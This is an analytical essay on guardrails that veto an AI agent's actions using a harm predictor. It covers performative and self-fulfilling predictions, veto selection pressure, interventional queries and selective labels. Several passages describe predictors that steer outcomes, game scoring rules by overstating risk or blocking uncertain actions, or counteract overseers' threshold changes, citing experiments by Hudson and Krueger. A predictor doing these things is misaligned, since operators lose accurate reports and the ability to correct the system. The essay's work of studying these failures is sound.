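Developers could instead ask what would happen under each possible action. The forecast then no longer affects the outcome of a given action, but it can still affect which action people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm that easily applies to patches.

Suppose patch A has a 0.5 probability of interrupting a service and patch B has a 0.75 probability. The company installs the patch with the lower forecast and scores the predictor on whether that patch interrupts the service. If the predictor reports both probabilities accurately, the company installs A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If it reports 0.8 for A and 0.75 for B, the company installs B, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The forecast for B is accurate, and the false forecast for A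 isn't scored because A is never installed.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably prevent this for a single predictor if the company always takes the action that looks best. Hudson solves this by using at least two predictors and scoring each one relative to the others. If installing B makes forecasting easier, it does so for every predictor, so none gains an advantage. Hudson also proves that only such zero-sum scoring works, which implies that the right incentive is unlikely to arise by accident. The theorems assume that all predictors know the true probabilities.

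Hudson tested this with small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for their effect on a simulated decision maker's choice. Networks trained without the zero-sum objective became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the quality of the decisions stopped improving. With the zero-sum objective, accuracy and decision quality both kept rising.

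This shows that a network can learn to steer when training rewards steering. It is weak evidence about language models acting as forecasters, because Hudson built a reward for influence into the training, and ordinary training on text has no such reward.

### Why much ordinary training does not reward steering

The argument so far has concerned a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when choosing the best-scoring report. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that many training methods instead search for a performatively stable report, one that scores best on the outcomes it brings about when those outcomes are held fixed. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points, so they are honest.

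Repeated retraining is the simplest case. The developers release a forecast, observe how often failures occur, train the predictor to match that frequency, and repeat. In the server example, a forecast of 0 leads to a failure rate of 0.2, so the developers retrain the predictor to forecast 0.2. The rate then rises to 0.28, and in later rounds to 0.312 and 0.325. The forecasts approach 1/3, although each step makes the expected score worse.

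Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, behaves similarly if it treats each observed outcome as given. Suppose the current report is 0.2, so that failures occur with probability 0.28. Training treats that probability as fixed and raises the report, because doing so reduces the expected squared error. A method that used the same data and scoring rule but also accounted for the report's effect on customers would lower the report, because the expected squared error is then 0.2 + 0.2p², where p is the report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated gradient descent converges to a nearby fixed point if the forecast's influence is small enough.

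A related result applies to no-regret learning, in which a forecaster tries to do nearly as well over time as the best alternative. The alternative forecasts are scored on the outcomes that occurred, so the forecaster gets no credit for outcomes that another forecast might have caused. Under some technical conditions, a forecaster's average regret approaches zero if and only if its average error does.

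Developers see outcomes for only a sample of people, who may react to forecasts differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts that affect an app's existing users, its potential users, or both. In the worst case, the forecasts come true among the users in the sample but fail in the wider population. A guardrail's record with its first customers could be misleading in the same way, even if nothing in its training rewarded steering.

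Honesty also does not guarantee a good outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The forecast affects the probability of a run, and the two are equal at three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining moves a starting forecast of 0.5 down to 0.1 and a starting forecast of 0.7 up to 0.9. Both final forecasts are honest, and the AI does not choose between them for its own benefit, but the bank is nine times as likely to suffer a run in the second case.

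A predictor may reach such a fixed point without representing the effects it forecasts as its own. The post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that has learned only that some system's forecasts always seem to come true. The predictor simulates that system making a forecast, works out how people would respond, and revises the forecast until it matches their response. Hiding the predictor's identity from it would not prevent this.

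### Which training procedures the argument reaches

The steering argument applies most directly to procedures that compare forecasts by the scores they earn after release. In reinforcement learning with policy gradients, developers let a predictor try different reports and strengthen those that score well. In the server example, a report of 0 would score best on average, so training would favor it. Oesterheld and colleagues give two other cases. A system could learn the average score of each possible report and choose the report with the highest average. Engineers could also search over training settings and keep those that produce the best forecasting record. Even if each training run ignored the forecast's influence on the outcome, the search would favor settings that exploited it. Krueger and colleagues have studied this hidden effect in experiments.

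Hudson adds that competition between companies can also favor accurate forecasters, since customers may keep whichever one has the better record. Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariant training so that developers cannot select predictors by their accuracy after deployment.

The argument does not apply to a predictor trained once on fixed historical records. Its forecasts could not have changed those records, so steering could not have improved its score. Repeated retraining and ordinary gradient descent on new outcomes also create no direct incentive to steer, as long as nobody selects among the resulting predictors by their past accuracy. Both methods still leave open which fixed point the predictor will reach.

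Training a model on historical data can remove the incentive to steer without making the model indifferent to its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such data give the model no reason either to consider that influence or to ignore it. The records contain no case in which the model's forecast should have changed events but didn't. They do contain examples of people reasoning about how forecasts affect the world, and a model could learn to apply that reasoning to itself. Hudson likewise warns that a predictor might steer if it searches at run time for the forecast with the best expected score, whether its developers designed that search or it emerged during training.

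Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a discussion of the online post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, its author grants that training on data the model cannot affect seems safer, but argues that a sufficiently capable system could work out how to influence events on its first attempt. A critic replies that the author has not shown why a system trained this way would try to do so. The theorems about scoring rules cannot settle this, because they show which forecast scores best, not whether a network trained on old records will look for it.

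## The view that agency belongs to the whole system

People who hold a third view look for agency in the whole system rather than in the workings of the predictor, which the first two views disagree about. A guardrail's estimates feed into a rule that determines what an agent may do, so the predictor, the rule and the agent together steer events toward some outcomes and away from others. A company that checks only the predictor could find that it is not an agent and still be running a system that pursues goals nobody chose.

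### A classifier that plays chess

After a summary of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter, Raymond D, objected that the paper drew too sharp a distinction between a goal-directed chess program and a goalless classifier. Anyone could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If a few lines of code then play the top-rated move, the classifier has become a chess player, although the network is the same and its outputs are just labelled "moves" instead of "classifications". Raymond D added that people can also describe a language model as merely predicting text, so being able to describe a system in non-agentic terms means little.

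Another commenter went further and wrote that a Scientist AI is an agent if anyone plans to run the experiments it suggests or follow its advice. In a third, more careful version of the idea, the model and the way people use it may not be agents separately, but together they might be one.

Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the 2025 paper who posts as mattmacdermott, agreed that people can turn an oracle into an agent. But he rejected the claim that acting on an oracle's answers at all makes it as much of an agent as any other system. He argued that powerful agents are worrying because they select outputs that cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent those outcomes. If people respond differently, such an agent has to change its output to get the same result. An oracle's answers depend only on something like truth, whatever people do with them, so the outcome changes when people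 respond differently.

The chess example shows that both sides have a point. If someone rewired the code to play the lowest-rated move, the program would start losing, but the classifier would keep giving the same ratings. A network that wanted to win, and knew about the change, would give its best move the lowest rating. The classifier and the code together play to win, as Raymond D says, but the classifier alone does not try to. Part of the goal is in the code, and part is in the question the classifier answers, because a good chess move is one that helps to win. Similarly, people choose to ask a harm predictor about harm and choose what happens after each answer.

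### Tools and the people who act on them

An older debate about "tool AI" raised the same issue. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his model of a safe AI system. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another. In Karnofsky's account, an agent can make the same calculation as a tool, but it carries out the best action instead of only displaying it. By this standard, a guardrail is closer to an agent than Google Maps is, because its scaffold acts on the predictor's number without waiting for a person.

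The essayist Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. People ask a navigation tool for directions because they intend to follow them. When enough drivers follow them, they change the traffic and become what Gwern calls "appendages" of the tool. Each driver may get the best available route while the whole area becomes more congested, even though no part of the system has congestion as a goal.

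Gwern also argues that competition will push people to replace tools with agents. If human review takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The same pressure could affect what a guardrail does after a veto. Sending every blocked action to an engineer is slow, while telling the monitored agent to try again may take seconds.

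His other argument is that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose which data to study and how much computation to spend on a problem. Bengio and colleagues answer in their 2026 paper that the scaffold can search databases and run code for the predictor. They add that any learned component that chooses these searches should be judged by how much it reduces the predictor's error, not by its effects in the world. They leave the design of such systems to later work, so whether this arrangement can match an agent remains an open question.

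### How a veto selects

A guardrail can steer a company's decisions even if its predictor is honest. Suppose the monitored agent has two ways to deal with vulnerable software. Type A proposals patch the company's own servers, and type B proposals move the service to an outside provider. The agent proposes A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. The guardrail passes only 1 percent of A proposals, because most patches could interrupt a service, but it passes 50 percent of B proposals. After each veto, the agent draws a new proposal at random from the same mix until one passes.

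Of every 1,000 proposals, 900 are type A and 100 are type B. Nine of the type A proposals and 50 of the type B proposals pass, so type B makes up 50 of the 59 approved proposals, or about 85 percent. The agent mostly proposes patches, but the company ends up moving most of its services to an outside provider. The predictor has no preference for outside providers, and no engineer wrote one into the code.

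The retry rule determines how much this matters. Here is what happens to 1,000 decisions if each retry is an independent draw:

| Attempts allowed | Type A carried out | Type B carried out | No proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 50 | 941 |
| Up to ten | 70 | 386 | 544 |
| Unlimited | 153 | 847 | 0 |

Type B makes up 85 percent of approved actions in every row, but without retries the company usually takes neither type of action.

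The strength of the selection can be measured as

log₂(1/f),

where f is the fraction of proposals that pass. The unit is the bit, and each bit corresponds to cutting the set of options in half. In the example f is 0.059, so the veto applies about 4.1 bits of selection. If the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same proposal, unlimited retries make each acceptable proposal 1/f times as likely as before, or about 17 times, and rule out all the others. The measure shows how strongly a veto selects, but not what it selects for. About 2.2 of the 4.1 bits go into the shift from A to B, and the rest go into choosing among proposals of the same type.

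Choosing the single best action usually selects much more strongly than a veto does. An agent that picks the best of a million equally likely actions applies about 20 bits of selection, and one that picks the best of a billion applies about 30. A veto that passes 5.9 percent of proposals applies 4.1 bits however many options there are. It also does not rank the proposals that pass. With a threshold of 0.1, it treats a harm probability of 0.01 the same as one of 0.09.

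A veto with unlimited retries is closer to a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximizer. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each action, then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a version in which an action above the cutoff receives its base probability divided by q, and actions exactly at the cutoff share the remaining probability. If the base distribution consists of the monitored agent's proposals, and utility means low predicted harm, the veto in the example is a quantilizer with q = 0.059.

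In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use a heap of apples to explain the appeal of quantilizers. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random choice is very likely to be safe, while a search for an extreme apple might find only bad ones. By the same reasoning, if a random proposal has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an approved one has at most a 17-in-a-million chance, even if the predictor is useless at recognizing disasters.

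That bound is only as good as the base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted one would come from. There is no good answer for a guardrail, because its base distribution is the agent's proposals, and a company installs a guardrail because it does not fully trust them. A quantilizer's designers also fix q, whereas a guardrail's designers fix only the threshold, and f then depends on what the agent proposes. If only one proposal in a million passes, the same veto rule applies about 20 bits of selection. Retries also favor actions whose danger the predictor happens to underestimate. Limiting attempts helps with both problems, since with at most ten attempts no proposal can become more than ten times as likely as it was in a single draw.

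Limits on selection make a system less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect the safety gained from weaker optimization to justify the lost performance, because weaker optimization restricts an agent's planning and execution on every task. A veto is better targeted, since it blocks little on tasks where most proposals are safe. In the example, though, the company would need about 17 attempts on average to get one action approved.

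### What happens after a veto

In the first row of the table, 941 of the 1,000 decisions end without an approved proposal. The system then takes its default action, which matters more for this guardrail than anything it approves. If the default is to wait, the vulnerable software stays in use.

Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem in the 2026 paper. They note that when a guardrail supervises an agent, "the Guardrail decision is an action". They add that the system needs a conservative default to use when the proposed action looks more dangerous, but they don't say how to find one.

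A self-driving car shows why this can be difficult. One question Fornasiere and colleagues would ask a guardrail is whether steering left would avoid hitting a child crossing the road. Suppose steering left has a 0.2 probability of injuring someone and driving on has a 0.9 probability. A guardrail with a fixed threshold of 0.1 blocks the turn, and if its default is to drive on, the car probably hits the child.

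The 2026 rule handles this case better because it compares the proposed action with the default. When the default is to drive on, steering left lowers the log-odds of harm, so the guardrail allows it. If the default is instead to brake, with a 0.05 probability of injury, steering left raises the log-odds by about 1.6, and a guardrail that requires the increase to be less than 1 blocks the turn. The predictor gives the turn a harm probability of 0.2 in both cases, so the verdict changes only because the engineers chose a different default.

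The choice of default action supports the whole-system view. The guardrail is stricter when the default is safe than when it is dangerous, so whoever picks the default helps decide which actions pass. The best default may also change from moment to moment. Braking, for example, is a poor choice when a truck is close behind. A system that works out the best default for each situation is doing much of what an agent does.

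### Putting the goals in code

LawZero concedes that the overall system may be agentic even when the predictor is not. Fornasiere and colleagues write that developers can easily give goals to a language model through the software around it, even if the model only predicts text. The summary of the 2025 paper describes how to turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and continually feeding it the observed results of each action. Bengio and colleagues treat this as misuse that guardrails, security measures and law should prevent.

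Proponents of the design argue that it puts the goals where people can inspect them. Auditors can read a threshold, a default and a limit on retries, and debate whether each is right, which is much harder with a preference hidden in a network's weights. If several forecasts would each come true once released, the scaffold may pick the one with the lowest predicted harm, as long as that rule is written down.

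The A/B example shows a limit to this kind of audit. An auditor could read every line of the scaffold and find only a rule that blocks risky actions and a rule that tries again after a veto, neither of which refers to outside providers. The 85 percent results from those rules combined with the agent's proposals and the predictor's estimates. To find it, auditors would have to compare the actions the agent proposed with those the company carried out. Any company that keeps logs can do this, but it tests the running system rather than its code.

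### Words or facts

Some of the dispute is about words. In the LessWrong thread, MacDermott wrote that the two sides didn't really seem to disagree, and the other commenter answered that they might disagree somewhat. Both accept that people can build an agent around an oracle. A guardrail as a whole could count as an agent under the causal definition by Kenton and colleagues. If a software update made patches safe and moves to outside providers risky, the predictor's estimates would change, and the guardrail would start approving patches and blocking moves. It would adapt its behavior to keep harm low, even though the predictor alone has no such aim.

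Raymond D and MacDermott disagree about how easily people build agents by accident. Raymond D thinks this can happen as soon as an oracle's outputs affect the world in a consistent way, even without feedback, and doubts that developers can easily avoid it. MacDermott agrees that a scaffold with a feedback loop could produce dangerous agency, but considers it important that developers can choose not to build such a scaffold. The example of guardrails somewhat supports Raymond D's view, because an engineer could add automatic retries for convenience without realizing that they strengthen the selection.

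Whether the predictor has goals still matters, because it affects whether people can correct the system. Suppose the company notices that it is moving too many services to outside providers and sets a stricter threshold for type B. If the predictor has no preference about the outcome, its estimates stay the same and fewer moves pass. A predictor that favored outside providers could lower its estimates for type B and cancel out the change. The whole-system view is right that a system can have goals even when its predictor has none, but the system is much easier to fix when the predictor does not counteract the changes people make.

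MacDermott's reply explicitly excludes self-fulfilling prophecies, where the true answer depends on how the prediction is used. Whether a guardrail faces this problem depends on which questions its scaffold sends to the predictor.

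## Which question the guardrail answers

A scaffold can ask the predictor whether a risky patch will interrupt a service tonight, or whether it would interrupt the service if the company installed it. The predictor's answer decides whether anyone installs the patch, which makes the answer to the first question performative, meaning it can affect the outcome it predicts. The second question already assumes installation, so a veto doesn't change which answer is correct.

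### A question with no correct answer

Suppose the patch has a 0.3 probability of interrupting a service if the company installs it and 0 if the guardrail blocks it. The threshold is 0.1, and the scaffold's query is "Will this patch interrupt a service tonight?"

If the predictor reports a probability of harm of 0.1 or more, the veto rule blocks the patch and the true probability becomes 0. If it reports less than 0.1, the patch goes ahead and the true probability is 0.3, so no report is correct. More data or computing power would not help, because the predictor in this example already has all the relevant information about the patch.

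Social scientists studied this problem long before guardrails existed. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative public forecast changes the behavior it describes. Herbert Simon and the economists Grunberg and Modigliani replied in separate papers in 1954. Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leading candidate or the underdog. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Both papers proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

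Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof by drawing a line in a square. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome it leads to, both from 0 to 1. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. A continuous response is a line from the left edge to the right edge, drawn without lifting the pencil. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

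A veto rule puts a break in the line. In the patch example, the line stays at a height of 0.3, above the diagonal, until the forecast reaches 0.1. It then drops to 0 and stays below the diagonal, so the two never meet.

Continuity also guarantees less in more detailed models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even a well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

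### Why a gradual or random veto does not help

Engineers could restore continuity by making the veto gradual. Suppose the guardrail always approves a patch when the report is 0.05 or less, never approves it at 0.15 or more, and in between approves it with a probability that falls in a straight line. For a report p in that middle range, the probability of an interruption is

0.3 × (0.15 − p) / 0.1 = 0.45 − 3p.

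This equals p when p is 0.1125, so a correct report now exists. The guardrail then approves the patch with probability 0.375, and 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.1125.

That number is a poor measure of the patch's danger, which is what a company needs to know. A patch with a 0.9 probability of interrupting a service would have a correct report of 0.135, only slightly higher, because the guardrail would approve it less often. The report combines the danger of the patch with the chance that the guardrail stops it.

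The correct report can also be hard to find. A forecaster who starts at 0.11 and keeps correcting for the guardrail's reaction moves to 0.12, 0.09, 0.18 and 0, then alternates between 0.3 and 0. Roger Buck had taken Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to mean that a forecaster who keeps adjusting a public prediction can eventually make one that stays correct after the public reacts. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that the theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists, whether or not repeated adjustment leads to it.

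A predictor that may randomize its reports does not need continuity. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) starts from algorithms that keep forecasts calibrated even when an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. The forecaster runs such an algorithm for n rounds, saves the prediction rule from each round, and picks one of the saved rules at random for every new case. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n however people react to the forecasts, and the forecaster does not need to know their reactions in advance.

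In the patch example, a randomizing predictor could report 0.0999 a third of the time and 0.1 the rest of the time. The guardrail would then approve a random third of these equally dangerous patches for the company to install, and 30 percent of those would interrupt a service. Overall, 10 percent of the proposals would end in an interruption, and every report would be about 0.1, so an auditor who grouped similar reports would find the predictor very well calibrated. But each report would be wrong, since the true probability of an interruption is 0.3 after the lower report and 0 after the higher one.

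Perdomo uses an even simpler case to show how little calibration guarantees. An event happens with probability p + 0.01 after any forecast p up to 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 after any higher forecast. A predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it can come as close as desired to passing every calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, as high as any fixed forecast would produce here. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would give an expected squared error of only 0.01.

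Calibration therefore cannot identify a good prediction when predictions affect events. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must actively steer the data, which LawZero wants to prevent. A guardrail's designers can avoid choosing between good prediction and not steering by changing the question the guardrail answers.

### Asking about the action instead

The alternative is an interventional query, a question about what would happen if someone carried out a given action. In the patch example, it is the probability of an interruption given do(install). The do(...) means that the installation happens regardless of what would normally have caused or prevented it, including the guardrail. The correct answer is 0.3 whatever the predictor reports:

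| Report | Guardrail's decision | Probability that the patch will interrupt a service | Probability that it would if the company installed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.09 | Approve | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | Block | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | Block | 0 | 0.3 |

On Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's square, the response is now a horizontal line at 0.3, which crosses the diagonal once. An honest report of 0.3 leads to a veto and is still correct afterwards, although the company never sees the outcome that would confirm the report.

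To answer such a query, the predictor needs a causal model, because past frequencies can be misleading. Suppose patches of this type have a 0.56 probability of interrupting a service when the servers are busy and 0.04 when they are quiet. In the past, engineers installed 95 percent of them at quiet times, so the records show an interruption rate of

0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.56 ≈ 0.07.

The monitored agent ignores the load on the servers, which are busy half the time. If it installs the patch, the probability of an interruption is

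0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.3.

A predictor that confused "if the company installs this patch" with "among the patches that engineers installed" would report 0.07, and the guardrail would approve the patch.

Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to answer interventional queries correctly, including queries about the effects of releasing its own answers. They suggest training it on statements in do(...) notation generated from parts of causal models. They would also stage toy situations in which predictions influence outcomes and add the results to the dataset. Conditioning on the scaffold releasing an answer should change only the predictor's estimates about the future. The same should hold for an agent's actions. Given the query do(install), the predictor should not infer that a careful engineer checked the patch first.

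Many proposed actions will be new. The 2026 paper deals with this by assuming that causal laws stay the same over time, so that every future event follows a mechanism that also operated in the past. A patch may be new, for example, but if it restarts a database, the predictor can use what it has learned from earlier restarts.

Even under that assumption, the data may not identify the right mechanism. Suppose the records show only that patches and interruptions tend to occur on the same nights. The patches may have caused the interruptions, or engineers may have installed the patches in response to them. Both explanations fit the records, but they imply different results for do(install). The Bayesian posterior averages over them, so it reflects the uncertainty without resolving it. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their formal language does not yet include do(...) queries and leave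 that extension to later work.

However, an interventional query usually fixes only one decision. Suppose the monitored agent proposes to switch off the backups, which does no damage unless a later action deletes the data. If the predictor predicts that the guardrail will block any deletion, it can correctly give the first action a low probability of harm. That probability depends on the predictor's own later reports, so the prediction is again partly performative. A stricter query could also fix every later decision as an approval, but this would make many ordinary actions look dangerous.

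### When someone sees the number

Even with an interventional query, the reported harm estimate can affect events other than through the veto. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which influence events, from private ones, which don't. If only the verdict leaves the scaffold, the estimate is close to private. It becomes public if the scaffold refers a blocked patch to an engineer and displays the estimate. An engineer who sees 0.3 may make a backup and warn users before installing the patch anyway, while one who sees 0.1 may install it without those precautions. The probability of an interruption if the company installs the patch then depends on the reported estimate. The monitored agent could also change its behavior if it saw the estimate.

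The scaffold could hide the estimate, but the engineer would then have less information when deciding whether to overrule the veto. It could instead include the display in the query, so that the guardrail estimates what would happen if the engineer saw 0.3 and installed the patch.

The 2026 log-odds rule takes this second approach for predictions that users request, because the two harm probabilities it compares answer interventional queries, one about releasing the answer and one about abstaining. In LawZero's toxin example, the first probability is 0.30. Suppose it would be 0.05 without the release, because the user might work out the procedure some other way. The increase in log-odds is

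ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.05 / 0.95)  
≈ −0.85 + 2.94  
≈ 2.1.

With a threshold of 1, the scaffold withholds the answer. Both queries specify what the scaffold does, so neither has the problem that the question about tonight has. LawZero argues that such queries pose no special difficulty, because the effects of a prediction are "simply more causal chains" to model. That answers the logical problem, but predicting how a particular user will react may still be hard.

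Using log-odds makes the rule sensitive to large relative increases in small risks, which is useful for rare catastrophes. A release that raised the probability of a disaster from 0.0001 to 0.0008 would also score about 2.1, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.65 would score only about 1.0. However, Bengio and colleagues put a floor under the probabilities to keep the log-odds finite, and this can hide increases in very small risks. With a floor of 0.001, the rule would treat both 0.0001 and 0.0008 as 0.001 and calculate no added risk. Designers worried about very rare disasters therefore need a very low floor.

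### Choosing between forecasts that would both come true

Some predictions are useful only if people see them. Suppose the company wants to publish the probability that its servers will fail tonight. Bengio and colleagues propose a consistency condition for such a forecast. Write Q for the predictor's answer, y for the event, x for the background information and q for the published number. The condition is

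q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

In other words, the published number must be a fixed point of the predictor's own model. There may be several such numbers or none.

Suppose customers stay calm if the forecast is below 0.5, and the servers then fail with probability 0.05. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, customers rush to download their files and the probability rises to 0.9. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 both meet the condition, so the company, like the newspaper that forecasts a bank run, could honestly publish either.

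The Bayesian posterior still gives a single answer to whether the servers will fail. If the predictor thinks the company is equally likely to publish 0.05 or 0.9, its answer is the average, 0.475. Publishing that number would make it wrong, because customers would stay calm and the true probability would be 0.05. Bengio and colleagues therefore attribute the ambiguity to the choice of which number to publish. For each candidate number, the predictor gives the probability of failure if the company published it, which is well defined. The scaffold then looks for candidates that equal the probability predicted for them.

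The scaffold also chooses between the matches, and its audited criteria may favor the one with the lower predicted harm, here 0.05. Choosing by expected accuracy would instead favor the alarming forecast if the rush made failure nearly certain.

The scaffold deliberately influences what happens tonight by choosing 0.05, and its choice is only as good as the definition of harm. If the definition covers only server failures, the scaffold will not account for customers who lose files because a reassuring forecast led them not to make copies.

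Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more cautious policy for models that report fixed points, which is to use them only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable. There is exactly one if any change in the forecast changes the resulting probability by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. The customers in this example violate that condition, since a tiny change in the forecast around 0.5 moves the probability from 0.05 to 0.9.

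When no fixed point exists, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release the number that comes closest to meeting the condition. This is reasonable for a public forecast, but it would be dangerous for the question of whether a patch will interrupt a service tonight. Suppose the company blocks any patch with a reported risk of 0.1 or more, and a patch has a 0.15 probability of interrupting a service if installed. If the scaffold reports 0.0999, the company installs the patch and the report is too low by about 0.05. If it reports 0.1, the company blocks the patch, the actual probability falls to 0, and the report is too high by 0.1. The scaffold would therefore release 0.0999, and the patch would be installed despite its risk being above the threshold. The same would happen for any patch with a risk below 0.2, which in effect doubles the threshold. The 2026 design avoids this because its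 harm queries are interventional, but an engineer could reintroduce the problem by writing "will" instead of "would" in the query.

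## Whether the results of vetoes return to training

After a veto, nobody can observe what the blocked action would have done. Developers who want the predictor to learn from its deployment must decide how to treat blocked actions, and the most natural choices reward the predictor for influencing which actions get vetoed.

### The missing outcome

A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge grants bail. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call such data selectively labeled, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone records. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while consulting for a microlending company. The repayment record showed whether the company's model was right when it would have refused a loan that an officer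 had approved, but there was no record when it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused.

A model that learns only from approved cases can make serious errors. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to group A and one in ten to group B. The lender's model has a single setting, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. The higher the setting, the more strongly the model predicts that group B will repay and group A will not. With complete records, the best setting is 0, which treats the groups alike. But at any positive setting the lender accepts only group B, all of whom repay, so retraining pushes the setting to its maximum. The lender then keeps rejecting everyone in group A, and its records never show that they would have repaid. The missing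 outcomes alone cause this error, since nobody in the example reacts to the model's predictions.

### Counting a veto as "no harm"

The simplest policy is to log what happened. A blocked patch can't cause an interruption, so the log lists it as harmless. Suppose the guardrail blocks any patch with a predicted risk of at least 0.1, and developers grade the predictor by Brier score, where lower is better. A patch has a true risk of 0.05. If the predictor reports 0.05, the company installs the patch and the expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If it reports 0.1, the guardrail blocks the patch, no harm occurs, and the score is 0.1² = 0.01. The predictor therefore gets a better score by overstating the risk.

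For a true risk p below the threshold, an honest report has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), while a report of 0.1 triggers a veto and has a penalty of 0.01. The veto has the lower penalty whenever p is above about 0.0101, so the best-scoring predictor blocks nearly everything above 1 percent, even though the company chose to tolerate risks of up to 10 percent. Under the logarithmic score, the cutoff is about 2 percent. The best report for a very dangerous patch is also 0.1, because the log lists vetoed patches as harmless and a higher report would only increase the penalty. An engineer reviewing the vetoes could not tell a risk of 0.05 from one of 0.9, since both would be reported as 0.1.

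This calculation applies to training that gives the predictor credit for the effects of its reports, as reinforcement learning does. Ordinary retraining on the same log produces the opposite error, because the log records only what happened that night, even though the scaffold may have requested a prediction of what would happen if the company installed the patch. Suppose the guardrail has blocked every patch with a risk of 0.3. The log then contains many such patches and no interruptions, so the next predictor learns to report a risk near 0. The company then installs such patches, and 30 percent of them interrupt a service. The predictor trained after that reports 0.3 again.

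*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had relaxed their treatment because of the prediction, it would have removed the care that was protecting them.

### Leaving vetoed actions unscored

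Developers could instead score the predictor only on actions that went ahead. A veto then adds no penalty, while allowing the patch with a 0.05 probability of harm still adds an expected penalty of 0.0475. If training sums these penalties, the predictor minimizes its total by blocking every action whose outcome is uncertain.

Averaging the scores helps only partly. Suppose half of all proposals are routine restarts with a risk of 0.01 and half are patches with a risk of 0.05. A predictor that reports these risks accurately passes both and has an average score of about 0.029. A predictor that reports 0.1 for every patch has an average of about 0.010, because the patches are blocked and only the restarts are scored. It appears almost three times as accurate, though it has no more information about either kind of proposal. This policy therefore rewards the predictor for blocking whatever is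 hard to predict. It also doesn't constrain the risk reported for a vetoed proposal, since 0.1 and 0.99 have the same effect.

For the patch with a true risk of 0.05, the policies compare as follows:

| How developers score a blocked patch | Honest report of 0.05, patch installed | False report of 0.1, patch blocked |
|---|---|---|
| By what it would have done | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
| As "no harm" | 0.0475 | 0.0100 |
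| Not at all | 0.0475 | 0 |

Only the policy in the first row rewards honesty, and it requires information that the veto makes unavailable. The errors in the other rows are on the cautious side, but their direction depends on the scoring. If the company also counted complaints about blocked work against the predictor, the same training could favor reports that are too low.

### Steering that appears only under selection

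Removing such rewards from training is not enough if developers then choose among the trained models. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of this, in which a model could score well by doing the task as intended or score better by changing its future data.

In one test, the model predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. Predicting above 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in that round, but it makes the first number exactly 0, and so fully predictable, in the next round. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made such predictions. Another version of the test added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. In large populations, models then often predicted above 0.5, although the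 scoring rule had not changed.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The researchers trained the agents to count only the current round, so they should have defected. They defected without selection, but many learned to cooperate under population-based training, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent.

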